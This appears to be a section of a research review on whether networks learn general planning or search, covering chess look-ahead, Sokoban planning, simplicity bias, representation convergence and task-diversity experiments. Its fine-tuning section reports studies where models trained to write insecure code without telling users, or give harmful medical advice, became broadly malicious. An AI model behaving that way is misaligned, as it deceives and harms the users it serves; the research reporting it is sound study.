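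### Look-ahead in a chess network

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had no clear example of a network that had learned to search for plans, but they guessed that a straightforward network would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this guess on Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine that normally combines a network with a search written by people. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers and still plays well enough for a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

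The study collected about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its internal calculations should contain information about h4.

To find out, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its internal numbers for a single square into its calculation for the real board. Swapping the numbers for the square of the third move (White's second) was typically equivalent to lowering the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. For nearly all other squares, even the most damaging swap was equivalent to a fall to about 37%. They also found one component that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. A probe, a small formula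 fitted to the network's internal numbers, correctly identified where the third move would land 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right 15% of the time on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues identified 78 components that follow the movements of knights, bishops or rooks and seem to help work out the consequences of future moves. These components probably also have simpler uses, so training could plausibly have built them before the network could look ahead.

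Search requires comparing alternative lines of play, as well as looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues didn't test for this comparison. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network considers more than one line, since damaging its information about one often led it to choose the other. Cruz also traced look-ahead to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, which seemed to be near the limit. One would expect such a limit in a network with only 15 rounds of calculation.

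Cruz found that the look-ahead depends a lot on the type of position. The component that carries information backwards matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and much less in other kinds of puzzle. But the network seems to process the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways. So even within chess, the evidence suggests something between a single procedure and a set of specialized ones.

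The look-ahead doesn't always determine the move, either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would choose after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate. In 68% of them the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one, though the look-ahead still seemed to be working normally. The researchers suspected that the last layers were applying a general preference for safe play. When they shifted the network's internal numbers away from that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. Training had therefore produced both a form of look-ahead and heuristics in the same network, and the heuristics overrode the look-ahead in these positions.

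Leela is also weaker evidence for premise 3 than it first appears, because its developers trained the network to imitate the results of a tree search that an earlier version had run. Those results came from a search algorithm that people wrote, and they made unusually good training data. It is still notable that the network learned to look ahead instead of only recognizing patterns.

### Planning in Sokoban

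The puzzle game Sokoban provides a cleaner test. An agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban very well after training on reward alone, with no model of the game and no search to imitate. It solves more puzzles when it has time to run before its first move, which suggested to them that it was planning.

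In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used simple probes on a network of this kind to read off the route along which the agent would later push each box. The routes grew from the boxes and the targets at the same time, and changed when they ran into a problem. To check that the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one and altered the network's activations to favour the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then followed the long route in 90–99% of attempts when the route was for the agent and 56–81% when it was for a box. Random alterations of similar size worked at most about a third of the time.

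Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the plans predict pushes about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though training penalized every step by 0.1 points. The plan improves faster than usual during these circles, and about three quarters of the early ones disappear if the agent first gets six penalty-free steps to calculate. The network keeps its internal numbers from one step to the next, so walking in circles gives it more time to plan, and it learned to do this despite the penalty.

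Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compared several plans by their value, so they concluded, with low confidence, that it had plans but didn't search. A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, traced much of the mechanism in the weights. Some weights extend a route one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. The researchers say this answers the question of whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist.

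Calling this learned search seems fair if the term means a procedure that compares possible actions while the model runs, though the comparison is crude. The network does not measure route length. It tends to select short routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner.

The mechanism is general within Sokoban. The network trained on 10-by-10 grids, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when Taufeeque and colleagues made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as large. It is much harder to see how the mechanism could work outside Sokoban, because the weights that extend a route also encode what a push does. A reusable reasoning process would let someone replace the facts about boxes with the facts of chemistry, which is not possible with this procedure.

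Sokoban also matches the conditions in which the optimization-power model works best. The 2024 network trained on 900,000 levels that shared the same rules but each needed its own solution. Bush and colleagues also report planning in an agent trained on a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Reasoning in written steps

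The time limit used to be strict for language models, because they had to produce each word of an answer after a fixed number of layers. Models that write out their reasoning first can get around it. Each word they write becomes part of the input for the next, so they can store a result in the text and build on it. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 words of reasoning can carry a calculation through about 100,000 layers in sequence.

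Hubinger and colleagues expected that letting a model save and recall intermediate results would favour learned search, because it reduces the penalty on running time. The Sokoban agent similarly gets more time to compute by walking in circles. Developers of language models have increasingly used reinforcement learning to reward final answers that follow long written reasoning. Bush and colleagues compare the way the Sokoban agent revises its plans with the way DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly by this method, sometimes corrects itself partway through a solution.

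Written reasoning could also make search easier to learn. A model that only has decent heuristics for suggesting a next step and spotting a mistake can already try an approach in writing, see that it fails, and go back. It doesn't need to run a complete search inside its layers, and each improvement in suggesting or checking helps immediately. The same written routine works for a chess problem and a contract, which makes it more plausible that search doesn't get harder to learn as the number of domains grows. The model still needs to know enough about each domain to tell a good step from a bad one.

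Imitation may explain part of this ability, as it does with Leela. Language models learn from text in which people propose ideas, test them and change their minds. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a system trained to predict people might have to represent how they plan, and could then use the same mechanism to make its own plans. If so, the variety of training tasks might matter less than the large amount of human reasoning in the training text.

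## The argument from simplicity and compression

A model that learned to plan from human text could still store a separate imitation for each subject, such as one of how chess commentators think and another of how lawyers think. The usual reason to expect a single general procedure instead is that it takes less space to write down. This supports premise 3 only if the general procedure has the shorter description and training is biased toward short descriptions.

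### Why short descriptions predict well

The description length of a rule is the number of bits needed to write it down. Short rules that fit the data tend to predict well because there are so few short rules that a bad one is unlikely to fit by luck. Suppose a rule is wrong in at least 10% of cases. The chance that it gets 500 randomly chosen examples right is at most 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁷⁶. Fewer than 2⁵¹ rules can be written in 50 bits or less, so the chance that any rule this inaccurate fits all 500 examples is below 2⁻²⁵, about one in 33 million. But there are around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules of up to 1,000 bits, so a huge number of inaccurate ones could fit the same examples by luck.

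Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, turns this idea into a complete method of prediction. It gives each program that could have produced the data a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions. If a 100-bit program produces the true sequence, the method gives that sequence a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, however long the sequence gets. The total loss over a million predictions is therefore at most 100 bits, or an average of 0.0001 bits per prediction.

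Minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a practical relative of this method. It chooses the rule H that makes the following sum as small as possible for the data D:

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)$$

L(H) is the length of the rule, and L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to correct its mistakes. For example, listing 1,000 yes-or-no answers takes 1,000 bits. A 60-bit rule that gets 20 of them wrong needs about 150 more bits to identify those 20, for a total of 210. A 500-bit rule with no mistakes is worse by this measure, and it probably encodes accidents of the data.

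The training loss of a language model corresponds to L(D | H), since it measures how many bits are needed to encode the data using the model's predictions. The loss has no term corresponding to L(H), so if training favors short rules, something other than the loss must be the cause.

These results also assume that new cases come from the same source as the examples. They explain why a short rule for chess should work on new chess positions, but they don't guarantee that it will also work in chemistry, which is what premise 4 requires.

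### A list of turns and a way of finding them

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with a model that receives a maze and has to output a path from start to finish. If the path passes 5,000 junctions with two choices at each, listing the turns takes 5,000 bits. A procedure that explores any maze and remembers where it has been might take 2,000 bits to specify, regardless of the maze's length.

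The procedure is therefore the shorter description even when training uses only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a strong enough preference for short descriptions might produce a model that solves all mazes after training on only one. Task diversity and pressure towards short descriptions can partly replace each other.

However, a preference for short descriptions favours the shortest rule that passes the training tasks, which may be less general than the one the argument needs. An even shorter rule for the maze is to keep one hand on the wall and keep walking, which involves no planning. If all the walls in the training maze connect to each other, this rule is the shortest description that solves it. In a maze with detached walls, the same rule can lead round in circles forever.

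Compression also depends on there being regularities to exploit. Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be greatest in tasks where the details vary but the high-level features stay the same, such as board games, and they expect no benefit from compression in a classifier trained on random noise.

### The break-even point

With many tasks, the comparison is the growth test again, and a formula shows how its result depends on the numbers. Suppose a bundle of heuristics needs h bits per task, while a general process needs G bits once and then s bits of specific detail per task. For n tasks, the process is shorter if

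$$G+ns<nh,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad n>\frac{G}{h-s}$$

With G = 50,000, h = 1,200 and s = 200, the break-even point is 50 tasks. If each task needs 1,150 bits of specific detail instead of 200, the break-even point rises to 1,000 tasks.

| Tasks | Bundle of heuristics | Process, 200 bits of detail per task | Process, 1,150 bits of detail per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 107,500 |
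| 1,000 | 1,200,000 | 250,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 10,000 | 12,000,000 | 2,050,000 | 11,550,000 |

The saving therefore depends heavily on the share of domain-specific detail. At 10,000 tasks, the process saves 83% in one case and less than 4% in the other. If s is as large as h, the process saves nothing, however many tasks there are. The difference h − s is the amount that each task gains from shared structure, so the compression argument can't replace premise 1.

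The formula also compares only two designs. Suppose the 1,000 tasks fall into ten families of 100, and each family has its own process of 8,000 bits that leaves 150 bits of detail per task. The total is 230,000 bits, which is less than the 250,000 for the single process. The shortest design would probably have several levels, with a small core that every domain uses, larger pieces that related domains use, and facts that serve a single task. Compression favours reuse wherever tasks share structure. This is a good argument against completely separate heuristics, but a weaker argument for one process that does most of the problem-solving.

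### Short in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so a rule that is short in one language may be long in another. The standard reply is a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program for anything by at most a fixed amount, because one can put an interpreter for the old language in front of the old program.

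The fixed amount can be large, so this helps less than it seems to. If the general process takes 70,000 bits in another language instead of 50,000, and all else is equal, the break-even point moves from 50 tasks to 70, or from 1,000 to 1,400 when the tasks have little in common. The choice of language matters less as the number of tasks grows, but nobody knows which side of the break-even point real training is on.

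A neural network's architecture determines the relevant language by making some computations easier to express than others. A programmer can write "repeat until you reach the exit" in one line of code, but a network with a fixed number of layers and no loop needs separate weights for each repetition. A general search that fits in a short program may therefore need many layers in a network, unless the model can write its reasoning down.

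### Whether networks prefer simple functions

Researchers can measure which functions a network tends to compute before training by setting its weights at random many times and recording what it computes each time. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with a small network that has seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so the network's outputs can be written as a string of 128 binary digits, and there are 2¹²⁸ such strings. The network can produce almost all of them.

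If it had no preference, each string would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and nobody would ever see the same one twice. In samples of up to ten billion settings of the weights, some strings came up again and again. The curve that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted to the results gives the most common string a probability of about 1%. The common strings were all simple by a measure that works like a file-compression program, looking for patterns that repeat. This fits a general bound on the probability of a function f with approximate complexity K(f), where a and b are constants:

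$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

The reason is roughly that most of a network's weights can vary without changing a simple function. A network that always outputs 0 will keep doing so after many changes to its weights, while one that reproduces a complicated pattern needs most of its weights to be set precisely.

Probability also fell as complexity rose on other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function. This partly answers the worry about language, since a preference that appeared under only one odd measure would matter much less. But the measures don't agree completely, and Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which one best captures real-world regularities.

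A correlation like this doesn't show that the preference for simplicity causes networks to generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by weakening the preference. They used a type of network whose behaviour becomes chaotic when the random starting weights are large, which makes complicated functions more common. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes on them, then tested it on the other 64, using 1,000 different starting points.

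About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training examples perfectly, so a learner with no preference among them could only guess the rest. The network with the normal preference for simple functions did well on simple targets, while the one with the weaker preference did much worse. Both did badly on very complicated targets. Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker preference made the simplest functions 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

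It failed because complicated functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to start out at any level of complexity. If the probability halves only with every two extra bits, functions of complexity 100 are together about a trillion times as likely as functions of complexity 20, and the training data can't make up for that. Normal networks are close to the point where the two effects cancel.

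Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns in networks that classify photographs and handwritten digits, though these networks are too large for the full calculation. They think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from tendencies that training itself introduces, rather than from simplicity.

The main limitation for premise 3 is that these experiments measure the simplicity of the function a network computes, not of the way the network computes it. A bundle of heuristics and a general process that give the same answers on all 128 inputs count as the same function. They differ only on inputs the heuristics don't cover, where the general process still applies but the bundle's output is only a guess. A preference for simple functions should then favour the general process, as long as its answers on those inputs are the simplest continuation of the answers the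 two share.

### Room for both solutions

Large networks have plenty of space for a bundle of heuristics. In a 2017 experiment cited by Valle Pérez and colleagues, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave photographs random labels and found that networks could memorize them in not much more time than they took to learn the real ones. The 12 million bits that the bundle needs for 10,000 tasks are less than 0.01% of the 160 billion bits in a model with 10 billion 16-bit weights.

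A language model is still under pressure to compress, because it has much more to learn than 10,000 small tasks. Its training text can run to ten trillion words. If each word carries 5 bits of unpredictable information, that is 50 trillion bits, about 300 times what the model can hold. It can't memorize everything, so saving space in one place leaves room for better predictions elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as pressure to get as much performance as possible from a given capacity. Developers can also add pressure deliberately, for instance by penalizing large weights.

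The preference for simplicity doesn't depend on a shortage of space. If each extra bit of description halves the share of weight settings that implement a solution, even a small percentage saving matters a great deal. With 1,100 tasks and 1,150 bits of detail each, the general process is 5,000 bits shorter than the bundle, a saving of 0.4%. Under that assumption, 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ times as many weight settings would implement the general process as the bundle.

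A number like that is unreliable because it assumes that training in effect picks at random among all the weight settings that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues found this to be a good approximation for small networks, but gradient descent may never reach a general process if a partly formed one doesn't reduce the loss. Nobody has shown that the approximation holds for a choice between whole ways of reasoning in a large model.

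### More tasks, fewer solutions

Another version of the argument concerns the number of solutions instead of their length. Every task a model has to perform rules out some ways of representing the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, infer that training on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions, and so makes models more alike. They add that bigger models are more likely to find the best solution, and that a preference for simplicity narrows the options further. Their hypothesis is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with pictures and texts as the shadows the prisoners see on the wall.

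Adding tasks shrinks the set of solutions that get every task right, but this doesn't by itself favour a general process, because a bundle of heuristics that gets every task right stays in the set. Such a bundle gets longer as more tasks are added, and only the preference for simplicity counts against it.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some methods teach a network to tell which things occur together, and in the ideal case the similarity between its representations of a and b becomes, up to a constant,

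$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. With logarithms to base 2, two things that occur together eight times as often as chance have a similarity of 3. If a photograph and a sentence are both complete records of the same event, a network that sees only photographs and one that sees only sentences will arrive at the same similarities. In a test with colours, Huh and colleagues got roughly the arrangement that people perceive both from which colours appear together in pictures and from how texts use the colour words.

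*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* acknowledges that records of real events are rarely complete. For example, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Longer and more detailed captions made language models match vision models better, as one would expect if missing information partly explains the mismatch.

Their main evidence comes from comparing trained models. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use pictures with captions. For each picture, they list the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for the captions with the language model, then score the two models by the share of entries that each picture's list has in common with its caption's list. Better language models matched vision models more closely. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks resembled each other more.

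The highest match between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1, which means that the two models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. This is still far above chance, since unrelated models would score about 0.01 with about a thousand pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this score and 1 is noise or real disagreement.

### What has survived of the hypothesis

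Part of the apparent convergence between models came from how similarity was measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger models describe each input with more numbers, which raises some similarity scores even between unrelated models. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so a good match by luck is more likely.

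Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then recalculating the score. They repeated this many times to find what chance alone can produce, and counted only the part of the real score above that level. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure that compares the whole arrangement of the data, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure based on nearest neighbours.

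Better models agree more on which things are close to each other, but there is little evidence that they agree on how close those things are or on the overall layout. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis. They found the same pattern between language models and video models.

A later paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), objects that the measures Gröger and colleagues contrasted differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Its alternative measure, as described in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), takes the shortest set of links that joins all the data points in each model and counts the links that two models share. The overlap grows with model size, which suggests that models come to share some large-scale structure, though the trend weakens when the links must also have similar lengths.

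Researchers agree less on what causes the convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that they haven't settled what the models are converging to, and argues that the models' capacity probably doesn't fully explain it, because a representation also depends on the data. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that developers tend to build systems that resemble people and suit the same hardware, which would make models similar for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world.

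The criticism most relevant to premise 3 is in *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studies language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and finds that they represent their inputs in similar ways but reason about them differently. It compares this with mammals, whose early visual processing is similar across species while their planning and decision-making differ widely. Untrained models were even more similar than trained ones, with a score of 0.864 against 0.612, so some of the similarity must come from the shared architecture. Gröger and colleagues found this kind of measure unreliable without correction, so the size of the gap may be misleading. The distinction between representation and reasoning still seems right, because a chess player and a cook could agree perfectly on which objects in a kitchen are alike without sharing any method of reasoning.

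### Shortcuts

It is also hard to say what a shared representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of similarity can't determine this. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, two networks can match perfectly whether both respond to cows or both respond to grass.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues named such cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut is a rule that works on test examples resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but changing the positions showed that it had learned where the shapes were instead of what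 they looked like.

The preference for simplicity counts against the argument when a shortcut is simpler than a general solution. A network picks up position more easily than shape, just as following the wall is simpler than searching a maze. Huh and colleagues concede that systems built for one purpose may benefit from shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Their examples are predicting protein shapes and keeping a car in its lane, two tasks that may have little in common.

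The best reply is that varied training makes shortcuts fail. Suppose a correct rule takes 2,000 bits to describe, while a shortcut takes 100 bits but gets 1% of examples wrong, and correcting each mistake takes 10 bits. The shortcut then needs 100 bits plus an average of 0.1 bits per example, so the correct rule has the shorter total description after 19,000 examples. If the shortcut never fails during training, though, more examples of the same kind don't help. A network that identifies cows by the grass around them might learn about cows from a hundred photographs of cows on beaches, but not from a million more of cows on grass.

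Diverse training can still leave a model with a collection of shortcuts, each reliable in its own domain. Simple shortcuts lower h in the break-even calculation. If h is 300 bits per task, a general process with 200 bits of detail per task needs 500 tasks to break even instead of 50, and if h is below 200 bits, it never does. Variety *within* each domain matters as well as the number of domains, because that variety makes the shortcuts fail.

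The prediction from simplicity can fail badly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on simulated orbits that all obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, a short, general rule. The models predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers adapted the models to predict forces, the formula that best fit their predictions was a meaningless combination of masses and distances. The models had apparently found some other way to predict orbits.

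By contrast, Pablo Lemos and colleagues had recovered Newton's law in 2022 from thirty years of real data on the solar system. Their network had the symmetries of space and Newton's second and third laws built in, so it only had to find the formula for the force. This difference fits the point about languages, because the law of gravitation is short in the language of a physicist or of a network whose design already contains most of mechanics, but it may not be short in the language of a general-purpose network.

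### Broad and narrow fine-tuning

Some of the most direct evidence that broad solutions can be easier to learn comes from fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why a model they fine-tuned on harmful medical advice became harmful in general. The model could have fit the examples by learning to give bad advice only about medicine. The researchers were able to produce such a model by penalizing any change in its answers on other subjects.

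They then compared the efficiency and stability of the two versions. The broad version was more efficient, reaching a lower loss on the medical examples for the same amount of change to the model. It was also more stable. When they disturbed what each version had learned with random noise, the narrow version got worse faster. The broad version had both advantages even though nothing in the examples required it.

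This resembles what premise 3 predicts. Unlike a broad trait, a narrow one has to include a condition for when it applies, such as "only if the question is about medicine". The size of the weight change is only a rough proxy for description length, but both favor solutions that need little adjustment.

However, the result concerns a character trait rather than a way of solving problems. "Be harmful" can be applied to medicine and finance without any new knowledge, whereas adapting a method for planning a synthesis to plan a lawsuit takes a lot of new knowledge. The model had also been trained on a great deal of text about malicious people before fine-tuning, so it probably had a general representation of harmfulness that fine-tuning only had to strengthen. In the break-even calculation, this means earlier training had already supplied the 50,000 bits for G, and the broad solution only had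 to require fewer bits than the narrow one for a single further task.

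## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

The break-even formula predicts that a network will store a separate solution for each task when there are few training tasks, and switch to a general method when there are enough of them. Researchers can't test this on a large language model because nobody knows how many tasks its training text contains, so several teams have trained small networks on artificial tasks that they could count.

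### Learning a task from the prompt

Most of these experiments rely on in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. If a prompt reads "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", a language model will usually continue with "pain" without being told to translate. OpenAI researchers showed in 2020 that GPT-3 did much better on many tasks when the prompt included a few examples.

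The translation example doesn't show how the model finds the right rule. Its training data paired English with French many times, so the examples in the prompt may only help it recognize a familiar task and pick a rule it has already learned, which a bundle of heuristics could do. Alternatively, the model may work out the rule from the examples. In that case, the prompt supplies the knowledge k_d, and the same procedure P could handle an entirely new task. Only a test on an unfamiliar task can distinguish these explanations, and researchers can easily create such a task if they control all the training data.

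### Linear regression with a limited list of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did this with linear regression. Each task is a list w of eight hidden numbers. An input x also consists of eight numbers, and the correct answer is

$$y = w\cdot x + \text{noise}$$

A task is like a shop that sells eight goods. The hidden numbers are its prices, x gives the quantities in a basket, and y is the bill plus a small random error. The network receives up to 16 baskets from one shop and predicts each bill from the earlier baskets and bills.

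The researchers drew M price lists at random and trained the network only on shops with those prices, using new baskets every time. They then tested it in shops with new prices. Regression suits this test because mathematicians know the best possible method for each situation, so the researchers could compare the network's predictions with those of both methods.

The memorizing solution knows the M price lists and nothing else. It averages them, giving each list wᵢ a weight that depends on how well it explains the bills so far:

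$$\text{weight}_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2\right)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. No method does better in the shops from training.

Ridge regression works for any shop. It estimates the prices directly from the baskets X and the bills y:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The term σ²I shrinks the estimate towards zero when there are few examples. No method does better if the prices can be any values the random draw could have produced.

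An example with one good shows how the solutions differ. Suppose the training shops charged 1 and 3, and a new shop charges 1.8. Every basket contains one item, and for simplicity every bill at the new shop is exactly 1.8.

| Bills seen | Memorizing solution's estimate | Ridge regression's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.76 |

More evidence makes the memorizing solution worse, because it becomes ever more certain that it is in the nearest shop on its list.

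With up to about 64 training tasks, the network closely matched the memorizing solution, doing as well as possible in familiar shops and badly in new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and with 32,768 it did about as well as ridge regression in new shops. The pattern was the same for price lists halfway between two training lists. On these, the network did no better than the memorizing solution after training on 32 tasks. After 1,024 it did better but fell short of ridge regression, and after 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

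The change looks gradual so far, but a sharper switch appeared when Raventós and colleagues trained the network more on the same tasks. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, the extra training made the network more specialized. Above the threshold, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, although one would expect more training on the same tasks to make any network more specialized. They got the same threshold whether they enlarged the batches or doubled the number of training steps.

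This is good evidence for part of premise 3. Even above the threshold, the memorizing solution has a lower loss on the training tasks, so the loss alone can't explain why the network moved away from it. The researchers also tested whether the network was using a blurred version of the lists because it couldn't keep all 32,768 apart. They blurred the memorizing solution by the amount that worked best in new shops, and the network still did better.

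The threshold also grew slowly, by about 2,000 tasks for each additional hidden number. It was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 hidden numbers, 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. The number of tasks needed to cover all possible combinations of hidden numbers grows exponentially, so the network can't have succeeded by having trained on a similar task for every new one.

Larger networks need more training tasks to reach the general solution, at least up to a certain size. A bigger network has more room to memorize the training tasks. A smaller network, with four layers instead of eight, had a threshold of only about 2¹¹·⁵, or 2,900 tasks. Adding layers to it or widening it raised the threshold, while widening the larger network made no difference. These results don't fit well with the view that general reasoning follows from scale alone. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but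 also made the network's predictions less accurate. Below the threshold, more data without more tasks made performance on new tasks worse.

### Loss against complexity

In networks trained on fewer tasks than the threshold, predictions first approached those of ridge regression, then moved away as training went on. If ridge regression is simpler, it's not obvious why training would move a network's predictions toward it and then away.

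Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a tradeoff between loss and complexity. They studied regression and two other kinds of task. In one of these, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. The memorizing solution infers which of the D training urns the balls came from, while the general solution uses counts of the balls drawn so far. In the other, the network labels an item, either by remembering the labels of items from training or by copying the label of a matching item in the prompt.

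They treat training as if it were weighing up the two solutions by Bayes' rule. The log odds in favour of memorizing after N training steps are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

ΔL is how much lower the training loss is for the memorizing solution than for the general one. K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorizing and general solutions, which the researchers estimated by compressing each solution's code and data with ordinary compression programs. The constants α, β and γ describe how quickly the network learns from data and how strongly it favors simpler solutions. The network should behave like the general solution when η is well below zero and like the memorizing solution when η is well above zero. In between, its predictions should be a weighted average of the two.

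Suppose that 64 tasks give a loss advantage of 0.1 and a complexity term of 20, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Then η = 0.1√N − 20 after N training steps. At 10,000 steps η is −10, so the general solution dominates. At 40,000 steps η is 0 and neither solution is favored, and by 90,000 steps η is +10 and the network memorizes. The switch happens because the complexity term applies in full from the start, while evidence for the more accurate memorizing solution accumulates during training.

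More tasks change both terms. The list gets longer, and its loss advantage shrinks because a long enough list covers nearly everything that could come up. If 256 tasks give a complexity term of 60 and a loss advantage of 0.05, the two solutions are level only after 1.44 million steps. Quadrupling the number of tasks has made the general solution last 36 times as long. With very few tasks, the list is hardly longer than the general method and much more accurate, so memorizing wins almost immediately.

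The real networks behaved much as this predicts. The researchers fitted only the three constants in each experimental condition, and the formula matched the network's predictions throughout training, with an average R² of 0.97 in regression (1 would be a perfect fit). It also correctly predicted that the lifetime of the general solution would grow faster than the number of tasks. The penalty on complexity was weaker in wider networks, which is consistent with the larger threshold Raventós and colleagues saw in bigger networks.

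The formula assumes a simplicity bias, so its success isn't independent proof of one, although the fit got much worse without it. Wurgaft and colleagues also had to adjust the measure of complexity. In three conditions, the compressed sizes of the two solutions were nearly equal when there were few tasks, and the researchers multiplied the general solution's code size by five to make the predictions work. They tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks, not on new ones.

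Wurgaft and colleagues dispute one of the earlier conclusions. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks still did well on new tasks after 100,000 steps, but they were approaching the memorizing solution faster than the general one. They infer that the general solution would eventually fade at any of the task numbers they tried, and that the threshold is only the point at which fading takes longer than anyone trains. The experiments aren't quite comparable, since 512 tasks is well below the threshold of even the small network in the 2023 study, and that study followed its small networks for two million steps. Still, the later account seems safer, because the memorizing solution always has some advantage on the training tasks.

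That matters for premise 3 because a preference for simplicity can make a general process appear without making it permanent. Language models are probably more likely to keep such a process, since developers usually train them on most of their text only a few times.

### A network with an exact solution

Experiments like these leave some doubt about whether the result depends on details of the training. Solving a simple network on paper removes that doubt. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) analysed a single-layer network that does regression from examples in the prompt. They derived formulas for its weights at every moment of training, and simulations matched the formulas.

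If it has learned the task well and the prompt contains many examples, the network predicts

$$\hat{y} = \frac{D}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

for a new input x_q, where D is the number of values in an input and N the number of examples. In words, it adds up the earlier answers, giving each a weight that depends on how similar its input is to the new one.

With D = 10, the network has 110 weights that matter. Each training example comes from a different task and puts one constraint on those weights. Ten tasks leave most of the weights undetermined, so the network fitted its training examples almost perfectly while its predictions on new tasks got worse. With 100 tasks, the error on new tasks fell throughout training.

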